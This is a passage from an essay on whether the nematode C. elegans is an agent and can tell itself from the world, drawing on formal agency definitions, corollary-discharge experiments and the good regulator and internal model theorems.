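Here $q_H$ and $q_M$ are the amounts of the better and the worse food, $\beta$ is the weight on the better food, and $\rho$ reflects how easily one food can replace the other. For $\rho$ between 0 and 1, a little algebra shows that a worm which maximises $U$ follows exactly the first curve, with

$$k = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}, \qquad r_0 = \frac{1}{\rho}\log_{10}\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}.$$

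With $\beta = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.5$, for example, both formulas predict that worms direct 69% of their pumps to the better food at equal prices. One formula describes a consumer with preferences and the other a dial that turns as the density changes, and each has two adjustable numbers. No measurement of how worms divide their pumps between these streams could favor one formula over the other.

It is also unclear what the worm would be maximising. A worm maximising its intake of the better food would always stay in that stream. A worm maximising the number of bacteria it ate would stay in the denser stream, and one maximising its growth would do nearly the same, because the two foods support fairly similar growth rates. But worms usually ate some of both. Katzen and colleagues suggest that they may benefit from variety or from checking the other side, or that they can't stop a head swing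 quickly enough.

The utility description would be more useful if it also predicted other behavior. Millet and colleagues found that worms discount hard-to-eat food roughly as economic models predict, apparently by leaving patches of different foods at different rates. Leaving a patch is a different behavior from bending the head toward a stream, so a utility function that predicted both would capture a pattern that neither response curve captures alone. Some evidence also counts against a single ranking. Katzen and colleagues note that worms' choices between pairs of odors are mostly consistent but have many exceptions, and *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* traces some irrational behavior to individual cells.

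Don Ross, a philosopher and economist, would not regard "as if" agency as second-best. In *Why people are atypical agents*, he argues that we can apply the concept of agency more consistently if we take insects as the standard case. In later work he adds, as a reason, that an insect's preferences stay much the same throughout its life, whereas a person's preferences change with age and company. One utility function may therefore describe an insect well, while a person is more like a country, whose policies change with its governments.

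Worms fit this picture less well than Ross's insects, since a day's experience with the two foods changed the worms' preferences. Ross could reply that the way worms learn is fixed. But his argument doesn't establish how simple an agent can be, and an evenly swinging head is presumably simpler than what he had in mind.

### Agent or device?

If both kinds of description are always available, we could ask which is better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this question into a calculation. A "device" description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as "if the room is too cold, start heating". An "agent" description gives a goal, such as "keep the room close to 20 °C", and the observer works out which actions would serve it. If the observer starts out undecided between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives

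$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

$M_g$ is the average probability of the observed behavior under the agent descriptions, and $M_d$ is the same for the device descriptions. The observer can weight both averages in favor of simpler descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid of walls and colored balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle's possible goals were the four balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the last move and whatever was in the square ahead. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds favored the device description by over 200 million to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favored the agent description by more than 900 to 1. They also favored the agent description, by nearly 100,000 to 1, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because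 the balloon was hard to reach by accident. The odds favored the device description for a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall.

That last verdict depends on the list of goals, which didn't include "avoid walls". An observer who added that goal might have reached a different verdict. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability depends on what the observer already knows. They place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because its two descriptions are about equally simple. By the algebra above, the same seems true of a worm choosing between two streams.

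The measure also makes a worm's probability of being an agent depend on what the observer knows about biology. Before anyone knew how worms climb gradients, "it wants to reach the food" may have been the shortest good description of their paths. "It turns more often when the smell is fading" is nearly as short and also predicts their wandering. By this measure, anyone who learns the second rule should think the worm less likely to be an agent, although the worm hasn't changed. This is reasonable if agency is a matter of which description an observer should use, but strange if it is a fact about worms.

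Another objection is that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves exactly as if it had the goal of stopping the water.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper's example of a rock in a pipe does not meet this definition, because the rock would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe. An observer can test for agency by experiment, changing the effects of a system's actions and checking whether its policy changes.

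Their example is a mouse on ice. The mouse can go left or right, and it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left.

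Kenton and colleagues add a control to check that the mouse changes its policy because of what its choice brings about. The experimenter disconnects the choice from its effects, so that the mouse ends up in the same place whichever way it goes. Moving the cheese should then make no difference to the policy. If the policy still changes, something other than those effects must be changing it.

We can apply this to a worm that crawls toward the smell of nourishing bacteria. An experimenter replaces the bacteria with ones that smell the same but infect the gut, like those used in the learning experiments. Crawling toward the smell now leads to illness instead of food.

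During its first few minutes on the new plate, the worm approaches the smell as before. Its policy hasn't adapted, so over this period it is no more an agent than the rock. After some hours of feeding and falling ill, it tends to avoid the smell. If we count learning within its life, the worm has adapted to a change in what its action leads to, so it fits the definition.

The control is harder to pass. Experimenters often train worms by leaving them for hours on a plate covered with the harmful bacteria, where they become infected wherever they crawl. The worms still learn to avoid the smell, so their policy seems to change because the smell accompanied illness, whether or not their movements made any difference. This experiment differs slightly from the control that Kenton and colleagues describe, because the worms can escape the smell when the experimenter later tests them. But it gives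 reason to doubt that this learning depends on the effects of what the worm does.

A population of worms evolving by natural selection, however, passes both the basic test and the control, even if no worm in it ever learns anything. Suppose the worms can't learn to avoid the smell, and the bacteria stay dangerous for thousands of generations. Worms with an inherited tendency to approach the smell will leave fewer offspring, and eventually most worms will avoid it from birth. In the control, every worm becomes infected wherever it crawls, so avoiding the smell brings no advantage and selection doesn't favor it.

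Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats in a similar way. The thermostat by itself is not an agent, because if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But engineers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. By the same reasoning, a worm that doesn't learn is part of an agent that also includes its ancestors and natural selection, but our question was about the individual worm.

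### Can anything fail to have a goal?

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ask when an observer can consistently treat a system as if it were an agent. They do not try to separate agents from everything else, and they leave open whether true agency requires more.

The observer imagines an environment in which an event called success may happen at each step. This imaginary environment, $\varepsilon$, stands for both what the system "believes" about the world and what it "wants". It needn't resemble the real world. The observer may attribute it to a system with policy $\pi$ if no other policy would make success more likely:

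$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success at least once} \mid \pi', \varepsilon).$$

Every system meets this condition for some environment. If success is impossible, all policies are equally good, including a rock's policy of lying still. We could exclude such trivial cases by requiring an environment in which the system's policy is the *only* best one. McGregor and colleagues show that such an environment exists for all deterministic systems, those that always do the same thing after the same history, and for no others.

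This is nearly the opposite of what we might want. A rock passes because it is deterministic and the observer can imagine a world that rewards lying still. A worm that responds to an odor only sometimes may fail, if the variation is truly random. When a system picks at random between two actions, its policy can be the best only if both actions are equally good, so a system that always took one of them would do just as well.

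A random policy can be the only best one for an agent with limited memory. To show this, McGregor and colleagues cite the puzzle of a driver who has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never turns off, he misses both. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he takes the right one a quarter of the time, which is the best he can do. A worm's random turns might likewise suit a searcher that remembers little, but the observer would first have to assume something about the worm's memory.

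Their work also shows that the beliefs an observer attributes to a system depend on the goal. If you need at least one message to reach a friend and will never find out whether it did, a second message is useful only if the first failed. The best route for the second is therefore the one you would choose if you knew the first had failed, even if it probably arrived. Similarly, McGregor and colleagues update the beliefs they attribute to a system on what it has sensed and on the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded. An observer who infers beliefs from behavior may therefore find false beliefs in a system that is acting perfectly well.

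### Does every answer depend on a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues generalize from results like these in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They argue that observers can judge whether a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices they must make first. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions into four properties and argue that each depends on such a choice.

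An *individual* needs a boundary, and there is usually more than one place to draw it. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. We could draw the worm's boundary at its skin or around its nervous system. In the second case, the gut belongs to the environment, and hunger is something the worm senses rather than a state it is in.

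Whether a system is the *source of its action* depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own method. In a model of the worm that contains only odor and movement, the odor causes the movement. Adding the activity of the worm's neurons to the model places part of the cause inside the worm.

The argument is strongest for goals. The behavior of a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 °C fits the goal of outputting 20 °C, and any behavior fits a goal under which all outcomes are equally good. To exclude such goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.

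For *adaptivity*, the observer has to decide what counts as a change in behavior. Hunger changes whether a worm crosses the sugar, but the worm's policy stays the same if the observer counts hunger as an input.

Abel and colleagues' argument is weakest where they call these choices arbitrary. They show that an observer has to choose, but it doesn't follow that every choice is equally good. Someone could draw a boundary around the front half of a worm and a spoonful of agar, but the two would separate as soon as the worm crawled off. A boundary at the skin encloses parts that move together and maintain one another. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might select frames by how well the frames predict or explain. They haven't yet defined a frame mathematically, so it is too early to say how much choice observers would have after excluding bad frames.

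Frames can also be wrong about the facts. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) compares how four fields would model a slime mold, a brainless organism that finds the shortest path through a maze to food. A simple feedback model from control theory leaves out memory, so it predicts that the mold won't improve from one trial to the next. A developmental biologist who treats the mold's parts as small cooperating agents expects it to cope with new problems. Experiments can test both predictions. Hallgren concludes that different models succeed in different situations and that agency is a feature of good models rather than an inherent property. But whether a model succeeds in a given situation depends partly on the slime mold itself.

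Predictive success won't always settle which frame to use. Within-life learning is better for predicting what a worm will do tomorrow, and evolution is better for explaining why worms hatch with the responses they have. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the two frames identify different agents. Anyone who uses that definition to call the worm an agent therefore has to specify the period over which its policy is supposed to adapt. Whether the worm qualifies then depends on what worms do.

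## Can a worm tell its own movements from events in the world?

Any animal that moves changes what it senses. A worm warms up when it crawls to a warmer part of a plate, but it would also warm up if it lay still while someone heated the plate. Its temperature sensors could respond the same way both times. An animal that can tell the two cases apart has self-world discrimination, the second of the four kinds of self-reference.

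Biologists call a sensory change *reafference* if the animal's own action causes it and *exafference* if something else does. A nervous system can tell them apart using a *corollary discharge*, a signal that branches off from a motor command and goes to circuits that process sensation. Its older name is "efference copy". Whitford and Ford (2026) explain in *A primer on corollary discharges* that many researchers prefer "corollary discharge" as the broader term, because the signal can branch off at various stages and need not be an exact copy of the command.

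### A fly with its head upside down

Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt introduced the term "reafference" in *Das Reafferenzprinzip* (1950), which describes an experiment on the drone fly *Eristalis*. When a striped drum rotates to the right around the fly, the fly turns right too. But when the fly turns right on its own in a stationary drum, the stripes sweep left across its eyes, and it doesn't turn left to follow them. One explanation was that the nervous system switches off this turning reflex whenever the fly moves by itself.

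Von Holst and Mittelstaedt twisted the fly's head 180 degrees and fixed it in place, which reversed the direction of motion across its eyes. When they rotated the drum to the right, the fly turned left, as they expected. In a stationary drum, the fly kept walking in tight circles. It should have walked normally if it had switched off the reflex.

They concluded that the nervous system compares what the fly sees with what its motor command should make it see. Let $u$ be the speed at which the fly turns and $w$ the speed of the drum, both positive to the right. The image moves across the eyes at $s = w - u$, and the fly's own turn should contribute $\hat{s} = -u$. Subtracting the prediction leaves the motion of the drum:

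$$s - \hat{s} = (w - u) - (-u) = w.$$

With illustrative speeds in degrees per second, the subtraction works like this:

| Situation | Image motion | Prediction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly turns right at 30, drum still | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| Fly still, drum turns right at 10 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Fly turns right at 30, drum turns right at 10 | −20 | −30 | +10 |
| Fly with inverted head turns right at 30, drum still | +30 | −30 | +60 |

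In the last case, the fly responds as if the drum were moving quickly to the right. It turns right to follow, which makes the remainder even larger.

The experiment shows how to distinguish a prediction from a gate. A gate weakens a response during a certain movement, whatever the animal senses, whereas a prediction concerns a particular sensation, so the animal should still respond to others. Whitford and Ford describe evidence for prediction in human speech. When people say "ah", their auditory cortex responds less than when they later hear a recording of it, but this suppression disappears if researchers distort the sound as the person speaks. In nematodes and crickets, according to Whitford and Ford, corollary discharges mainly filter sensation and inhibit reflexes, which a gate could do.

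### A signal that keeps the worm going

Ji, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2021), in *Corollary discharge promotes a sustained motor state in a neural circuit*, studied how worms move toward warmth. They raised worms at 25 °C and put them on a surface that ranged from 19 to 23 °C. Worms change direction so often that they sometimes cool down even during a run that takes them toward warmth overall, so something must keep them from reversing each time the temperature drops.

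The researchers recorded from neurons in worms that could make crawling movements but had little room to travel. AFD, the neuron that senses temperature, tracked the temperature whichever way the worm was moving. AIY, which receives signals from AFD, tended to track the temperature during forward movement but stayed quiet during reversals. Even at a constant temperature, AIY became more active when the worm started moving forward and less active when it backed up.

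AIY's activity still matched these movements after the researchers blocked its output with tetanus toxin, so the match did not depend on AIY causing them. Nor did it depend on AIY responding to the feeling of the body bending, because in worms paralysed with a drug, AIY still rose and fell with the neurons that command forward and backward movement. The signal therefore had to come from the motor circuit. Killing RIM, the neuron that also affects how worms respond to odours and sugar, abolished the signal, but killing AIB, AVA or AVB did not.

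Without RIM, AIY followed the temperature in both directions of travel, and the fluctuations reached AVA, which drives reversals. The researchers saw this in only three worms, but it fits the behaviour of many more. On the gradient, 102 worms without RIM made less progress toward warmth than 140 normal worms and were more likely to reverse after cooling down, especially when the cooling lasted 7 to 30 seconds.

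The signal in AIY is a corollary discharge that reflects whether the worm is going forward or backward, and it helps a forward run to continue. Nothing in these results suggests that it predicts a temperature. Ji and colleagues simulated a circuit in which a copy of the motor command returned to the sensory side with a strength of 1, 0 or −1. The simulated worms climbed best when the copy reinforced the current movement (1) and worst when the copy opposed that movement (−1).

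Subtracting reafference could prevent a worm from climbing a gradient. Suppose a surface gets warmer by 0.5 °C per centimetre and a worm crawls straight up the gradient at 0.1 mm per second. The worm warms by 0.005 °C per second, entirely because of its own movement. If its nervous system predicted this warming perfectly and subtracted it, the worm would have no temperature signal left to show that it was going the right way.

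Other work supports the idea that these signals can sustain a movement. *Behavioral control by depolarized and hyperpolarized states of an integrating neuron* reports that RIM stabilises reversals when it is active and forward runs when it is inhibited. *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes a much older example from the sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*, in which feedback from the feeding circuit to the brain amplifies the drive to feed.

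### Touch during a turn

A gentle touch near the head usually makes a worm back up, but it is less likely to do so while the worm is turning. Kumar, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Inhibitory feedback from the motor circuit gates mechanosensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans*, traced how this happens. They gave the worm's six gentle-touch neurons a light-sensitive protein, so that red light had the effect of a touch. A camera followed 30 to 40 worms on a plate, and when one began to turn, a projector lit it about a sixth of a second later. Turns are rare and last less than two seconds, so the researchers ran many trials and recorded 97,268 responses, 16,544 of them during turns.

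Turning made the worms less likely to reverse when light activated their touch neurons. It had the same effect when the researchers activated AIZ, RIM, AIB or AVE, neurons that lie between the touch neurons and AVA. But activating AVA caused reversals about as often during turns as during forward movement, and worms often abandoned a turn to back up. The turn must therefore block the touch signal before it reaches AVA.

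The researchers then silenced three types of neuron involved in turning, SAA, RIV and SMB, just after a turn had begun. The worms still completed the turn, but touch now made them reverse as often as it did during forward movement. In *An inhibitory acetylcholine receptor gates context-dependent mechanosensory processing in C. elegans*, Kumar, Sharma and Leifer (2024) later located the block in the RIM neurons, which have an inhibitory channel that responds to signals from the turning neurons.

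This corollary discharge is a gate. It suppresses responses to a stimulus from outside the worm, light used in place of touch, whereas self-world discrimination would call for suppressing responses to stimuli the worm produces itself. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the gate helps a worm escape from predators by letting it finish its turn. Similarly, a driver halfway through a difficult turn may ignore another car's horn without mistaking it for their own.

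### A worm's own carbon dioxide

The best candidate for self-world discrimination in *C. elegans* involves carbon dioxide. A worm in water gives off carbon dioxide and can back into its own plume when it reverses. According to *Tyraminergic corollary discharge filters reafferent perception in a chemosensory neuron* (2022), the RIM neurons release tyramine during reversals, which opens an inhibitory channel in the BAG neurons, which sense carbon dioxide. This makes BAG less active and cancels the worm's perception of its own plume. When the researchers disrupted this pathway, worms responded too strongly to carbon dioxide.

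In this case, the nervous system does suppress a sensation that the worm's own movement tends to cause. But the known mechanism inhibits the sensor during reversals, so it should also weaken the response to carbon dioxide from another animal. If so, the mechanism dampens the signal whatever its source, and it is useful because a reversing worm often meets its own carbon dioxide.

One could call the wiring a prediction produced by natural selection, but it would be about reversals in general and could not turn out wrong on a particular occasion. An experimenter could look for a more specific prediction by washing away the plume just before the worm backs up. If BAG's circuit compares expected gas with actual gas, the missing gas should itself produce a response, as the unexpected motion did in von Holst and Mittelstaedt's fly. If the circuit only has a gate, there should be no such response.

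### A self without a picture of itself

Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, think biologists have paid too much attention to how reafference is cancelled, and that organisms can also use it. For example, swimming lets a bacterium detect whether the concentration of a chemical is rising. A freshwater sponge, which has no neurons, pumps water through its body. Cells at the outlet seem to detect when clogged canals reduce the flow, and the sponge contracts to expel the blockage.

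Jékely and colleagues argue that reafference helped to make many-celled animals into units. A single cell can coordinate what happens inside its membrane fairly easily, but a body of many cells has to coordinate its parts over a greater distance. When one part of a soft body contracts, it stretches or squeezes others, and cells that respond to those forces are responding to the animal's own action. They call the resulting organisation a *body-self*, meaning the movement, sensing and bodily shape that together enable an animal to sense and act as one. An animal can have a body-self to a greater or lesser degree, and its brain, if it has one, is only part of it.

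*C. elegans* has a body-self by this definition. Its DVA neuron responds to stretching, and mutants that lack one of DVA's stretch-sensitive channels bend abnormally as they crawl. Another stretch-sensitive neuron helps control how sharply the head curves, and the body-wall muscles are also sensitive to stretch. Burge's account of primitive agency requires a movement to belong to the whole worm, and the idea of a body-self helps explain when it does. As the worm crawls, each bend affects what it senses, which affects the next bend.

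Jékely and colleagues believe that corollary discharge evolved later and gave animals a self in a richer sense, because their nervous systems then marked the difference between self and other. Their own examples suggest that an animal can separate the two without such a signal. The larva of *Platynereis*, a marine worm, has flow sensors at the very front of its head, where the water stays almost still as the larva swims. Because of their position, the sensors respond mainly to currents from elsewhere, so no neuron has to register that the larva is swimming.

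Other cases require more than a copy of the motor command. A fish that stops swimming keeps gliding, and water keeps flowing past the sensors along its sides. If its nervous system only subtracted the command, it would stop compensating too early. In zebrafish, suppression of these sensors can last into the glide, which suggests that it accounts for the movement's effects. None of the worm experiments has found anything comparable.

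The evolutionary part of the argument is hard to test because Jékely and colleagues must infer what early animals were like from living ones. They acknowledge that nobody has found corollary discharge in sponges, jellyfish or comb jellies, either because these animals don't have it or because nobody has looked in the right place. Like an animal, a robot vacuum moves, senses the results and has a body that affects what it senses. If it has no body-self, that is because Jékely and colleagues apply the term only to animals. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* goes further and ties felt sensation to these signals, but whether a worm feels anything is a separate question.

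### Recognising one's own young

Some nematodes appear to recognise themselves in another way. *Pristionchus pacificus*, the toothed worm that bites *C. elegans*, also kills the larvae of other strains of its own species but spares its own offspring. James Lightfoot and colleagues, in *Small peptide-mediated self-recognition prevents cannibalism in predatory nematodes* (2019), found that this recognition depends on a small protein called SELF-1. Part of the protein varies greatly between strains, and changing a single amino acid there can stop worms from sparing their own kind.

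Lightfoot and colleagues call this self-recognition, which is standard usage in biology. Immunologists likewise say that the body distinguishes self from non-self when it rejects a transplanted kidney. But the worm recognises a chemical label on another animal. Most *P. pacificus* worms are hermaphrodites that fertilise their own eggs, so their offspring are genetically almost identical to them and carry the same label. A worm needs no information about its own position, movements or condition to refrain from biting when it touches that label.

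The label also doesn't identify an individual. The system would not distinguish two sisters with the same version of SELF-1, and a larva with an altered version is at risk from its own parent. Even if a worm compares a larva's label with its own, the comparison only shows whether they match. That isn't enough for the worm to represent itself, which would require something inside it that changed with its own state and helped it choose what to do.

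### Keeping track of where one is

Andrew Barron and Colin Klein think insects have such a representation and nematodes don't. In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), they argue that an insect's brain combines information about its body and surroundings into a single model of the animal moving through space. This would be a self-model, the third kind of self-reference. Their main interest is subjective experience, but their claim about the model can be assessed separately. They contrast insects that return to places where they found food with hungry nematodes, which become more active and search without heading for any remembered place.

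Desert ants show what this kind of model can do. An ant wanders about in search of food and then runs almost straight back to its nest, even across featureless ground. To do this, it must add up the distance and direction of each stretch of its outward journey. If it has walked distances $d_i$ in directions given by the unit vectors $\mathbf{e}_i$, the way home is

$$\mathbf{h} = -\sum_i d_i\,\mathbf{e}_i.$$

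An ant that has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north is 50 metres from its nest. If an experimenter carries it 20 metres further east and releases it, it runs about 50 metres in the original homeward direction and ends up about 20 metres east of the nest. This error is good evidence that the ant was using an estimate of its own position, because nothing at the release point would have led it to the wrong place.

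Newer experiments show that worms navigate better than Barron and Klein could have known. The usual account is that a worm climbing an odour gradient times its turns well but turns in random directions. Kramer, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural sequences underlying directed turning in Caenorhabditis elegans*, filmed worms near butanone, which attracts them, and octanol, which repels them. They compared the real turns with shuffled ones, made by pairing each worm's starting direction with the angle of a different turn from the same video. Real turns were more likely to improve the worm's heading. Worms chose the better side slightly more often than chance, and those facing further from the right direction made larger turns.

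Kramer and colleagues also recorded neurons across the brains of 32 moving worms, identifying about 102 neurons in each. Certain neurons became active in a regular order during each turn. Some responded to where the odour was, and some anticipated which way the worm would turn. The researchers suggest that worms can compute their heading error, the angle between the direction they are moving and the direction they should take.

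That is more than Barron and Klein's picture of the nematode would lead us to expect, but a worm can correct its heading without keeping track of where it is. It could compare the smell on either side of a head swing, as it does when it steers gradually. Let $c_D$ be the concentration of an attractive odour when the head bends toward the worm's back, and $c_V$ the concentration when it bends toward the belly. A worm could turn by an angle

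$$\Delta\theta = k\,(c_D - c_V),$$

where $k$ is a constant and a positive angle is a turn toward the back. If the odour is equally strong on both sides, the worm doesn't turn, and the greater the difference, the more it turns. This formula is simpler than anything the neurons do, and it would fail if the odour were directly behind the worm. But Kramer and colleagues did find that worms turned no more accurately after long runs than after short ones. They infer that a worm gathers the information within a couple of head swings, so it doesn't need a record of its route.

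The worm does need to combine the odour with information about which way its head is bent. Kramer and colleagues studied head-steering neurons whose activity rises and falls with each swing, which makes them good candidates for this role. Jékely and colleagues point to another neuron, RIA, which receives a corollary discharge from the head's motor neurons. If the worm uses signals like these to steer, it takes account of its own movement to learn about the world. It would use the effects of the swing to locate the odour, rather than subtract them. It wouldn't need to represent the rest of its body or its place on the plate.

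*C. elegans learning in a structured maze is a multisensory behavior* (Eleni Gourgou and colleagues, 2021) poses a stronger challenge to Barron and Klein. Worms that had found food in one arm of a T-shaped maze tended to go to the same arm later, and this learning depended on touch and on sensing the body's own movements. So worms can apparently use past movements to find food they can't currently smell. They might remember where the food was, or might only have learned to bend a certain way at the junction.

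Psychologists have long tested whether a rat has learned a place or a turn by letting it enter the maze from the opposite side. A rat that remembers the place now turns the other way, while one that has learned a turn repeats it and ends up in the wrong arm. There is little reason to think a worm keeps track of its own position until it passes a test like this or makes the kind of error a displaced ant makes.

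## Does successful control require a model of oneself?

Worms find food, avoid strong sugar and head for the temperature at which they last fed, but no experiment has shown that they keep track of where they are. If controlling oneself or one's surroundings well required a self-model, the worm's success would be evidence that it has one, even without such an experiment. Several mathematical results connect successful control with models, but "model" means very different things in them, and the model is usually of something other than the controller.

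### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that holds a system steady against disturbances. Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove the claim in their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If they were right, a brain that keeps an animal alive would have to model the animal's environment. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, over 1,700 works have cited the paper, but people still dispute what it shows.

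In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in some state $s$, the regulator makes a response $r$, and the two together determine an outcome $z$. The regulator does well if the outcomes vary little, which they measure by entropy:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z).$$

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby assume that each state of the system has a fixed probability and that the regulator's response can depend on the state.

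Suppose that in one particular state the regulator sometimes brings about a warm room and sometimes a cold one. If warm rooms are more common overall, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing warm in that state. So a regulator that makes this entropy as low as possible brings about only one outcome in each state. It might still choose at random between two responses with the same outcome, but it would do just as well with only one of them. It would then follow a rule that assigns exactly one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because the rule determines its responses from the system's states.

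This result is much weaker than the paper's title. A paperweight keeps papers in place by responding to every wind in the same way, so it satisfies the theorem without containing any information about the wind. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection, that the regulator's rule could be constant. Conant and Ashby admit that some equally successful regulators aren't models, but dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, writes that their paper has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a mathematics paper. The theorem also equates success with low entropy, so a regulator whose animal always died at once would get a perfect score.

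The "model" in this theorem represents whatever the regulator regulates, which can be part of the animal. Conant and Ashby describe how a cow controls its blood temperature. If the blood cools, a centre in the brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But cold air on the skin can trigger the same response before the blood has cooled. A rule that links cold skin to heat production would count as a model, and a reflex could implement it. A worm that backed away from strong sugar every time would also have a "model" in this sense.

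### The beliefs of a heater

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers agents with memory and limited senses. An observer first decides which combinations of agent and environment are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, it and its environment stay within those limits forever. Let $R$ be a set of acceptable combinations that the two never leave once they are in it. When the agent is in state $x$, the observer can treat it as believing that the environment is in one of the states

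$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}.$$

For example, suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when a heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The heater switches off when the room reaches 21 °C and on again at 18 °C. While the heater is on, the room is at 18, 19 or 20 °C at the start of each minute, so the observer can say that the heater "believes" the temperature is one of these. While it is off, the "belief" is that the temperature is 19, 20 or 21 °C.

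These beliefs change sensibly with new evidence. When the sensor reads 21 °C, the heater switches off, and its new belief includes 21 °C. The heater forgets the exact figure, which a careful reasoner would remember, but Virgo and colleagues let an agent forget things as long as it doesn't rule out anything its evidence leaves possible.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator in this way. They assume that time passes in steps and that nothing happens at random, but not that the agent can observe everything. The model may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one state, so the beliefs attributed to it can never change. They treat the model as part of the observer's interpretation, although real patterns in the system make that interpretation possible.

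The theorem also applies to an agent that regulates itself, but the model is still of the environment. If the acceptable limits concern a worm's energy stores, an observer can use the theorem to attribute beliefs about bacteria to the worm, but not beliefs about the worm itself. If the observer instead drew the boundary around the nervous system, the beliefs would be partly about the worm's body, because the rest of the body would count as environment. But these would be beliefs only in the same undemanding sense as the heater's, and they would depend on where the observer drew the boundary.

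Worms also seem to behave partly at random, and Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend their result to random systems.

### What a bacterium models

Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. It applies to a controller that brings some quantity exactly back to its target despite a whole class of disturbances, even if the controller's own components vary a little. Under certain assumptions, such as linear equations, the controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. For example, it must be able to hold a steady value to cancel a steady push, and it must contain something that oscillates at the same pitch as a hum to cancel the hum.

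The bacterium *E. coli* is the standard biological example. It swims in runs and changes direction by tumbling, and activity in its receptors makes it tumble. An attractive chemical lowers this activity, so the cell keeps going. If the concentration then stays high, the activity gradually returns to its usual level, and the cell is ready to detect the next change. Let $a$ be the activity, $a_0$ its usual level, and $m$ a quantity inside the cell that raises the activity. Then

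$$\frac{dm}{dt} = k(a_0 - a).$$

The quantity $m$ keeps changing until $a$ equals $a_0$, so if the system settles, it must settle at $a_0$, whatever the size of the stimulus.

Suppose for simplicity that $a = m - s$, where $s$ is the effect of the attractant, and let $a_0 = 10$ and $k = 0.02$ per second. If $s$ suddenly rises from 0 to 6, the cell responds like this:

| Time | $s$ | $m$ | $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
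| Before the change | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Just after it | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 50 seconds later | 6 | 13.8 | 7.8 |
| 150 seconds later | 6 | 15.7 | 9.7 |
| Eventually | 6 | 16 | 10 |

A controller that adjusted $m$ only in proportion to the present error would not do this. If $m = 10 + 2(10 - a)$, the activity settles at 8, because the correction would fall to zero if the error did.

In the real cell, $m$ is the number of methyl groups, small chemical tags, on the receptors. Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues explained the connection to the equation above in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000). One enzyme adds tags at a roughly constant rate $V$, and another removes them only from active receptors, at a rate $ka$. So $m$ changes at the rate $V - ka$, which is that equation with $a_0 = V/k$. The year before, Uri Alon and colleagues had experimentally altered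 the amount of the tag-adding enzyme. This changed the cells' usual rate of tumbling, but after a stimulus they still returned almost exactly to the new rate, as the equation predicts.

This system models something in two senses. First, the tags record how much attractant is present, since $m$ ends up equal to $a_0 + s$. Second, $m$ stays constant when there is no error, just as a steady concentration does, so the cell has a built-in copy of the fact that concentrations around it often stay the same for a while. But this isn't a model of the cell, and it isn't a world model either, because $m$ doesn't represent what would happen if the cell swam in another direction.

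A more complete model would make the bacterium worse at finding food. If it swims up a gradient so that $s$ rises by 0.02 every second, $m$ never quite catches up, and the activity stays at 9 instead of 10. This lower activity keeps the cell from tumbling while conditions are improving. By the internal model principle, a controller that also contained a model of steady increase could bring the activity back to 10, but the cell would then lose the signal that it was going the right way.

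Wentworth says in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) that biologists describe *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of the world and using it to make decisions, while they actually model the bacterium with simple dynamics. The two descriptions are compatible if "internal model" has its engineering meaning. The worm's AWA neurons also adjust to the background level of an odour. If they do so exactly, through a similar loop, then under the principle the worm would have the same modest kind of model.

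### When competence implies a world model

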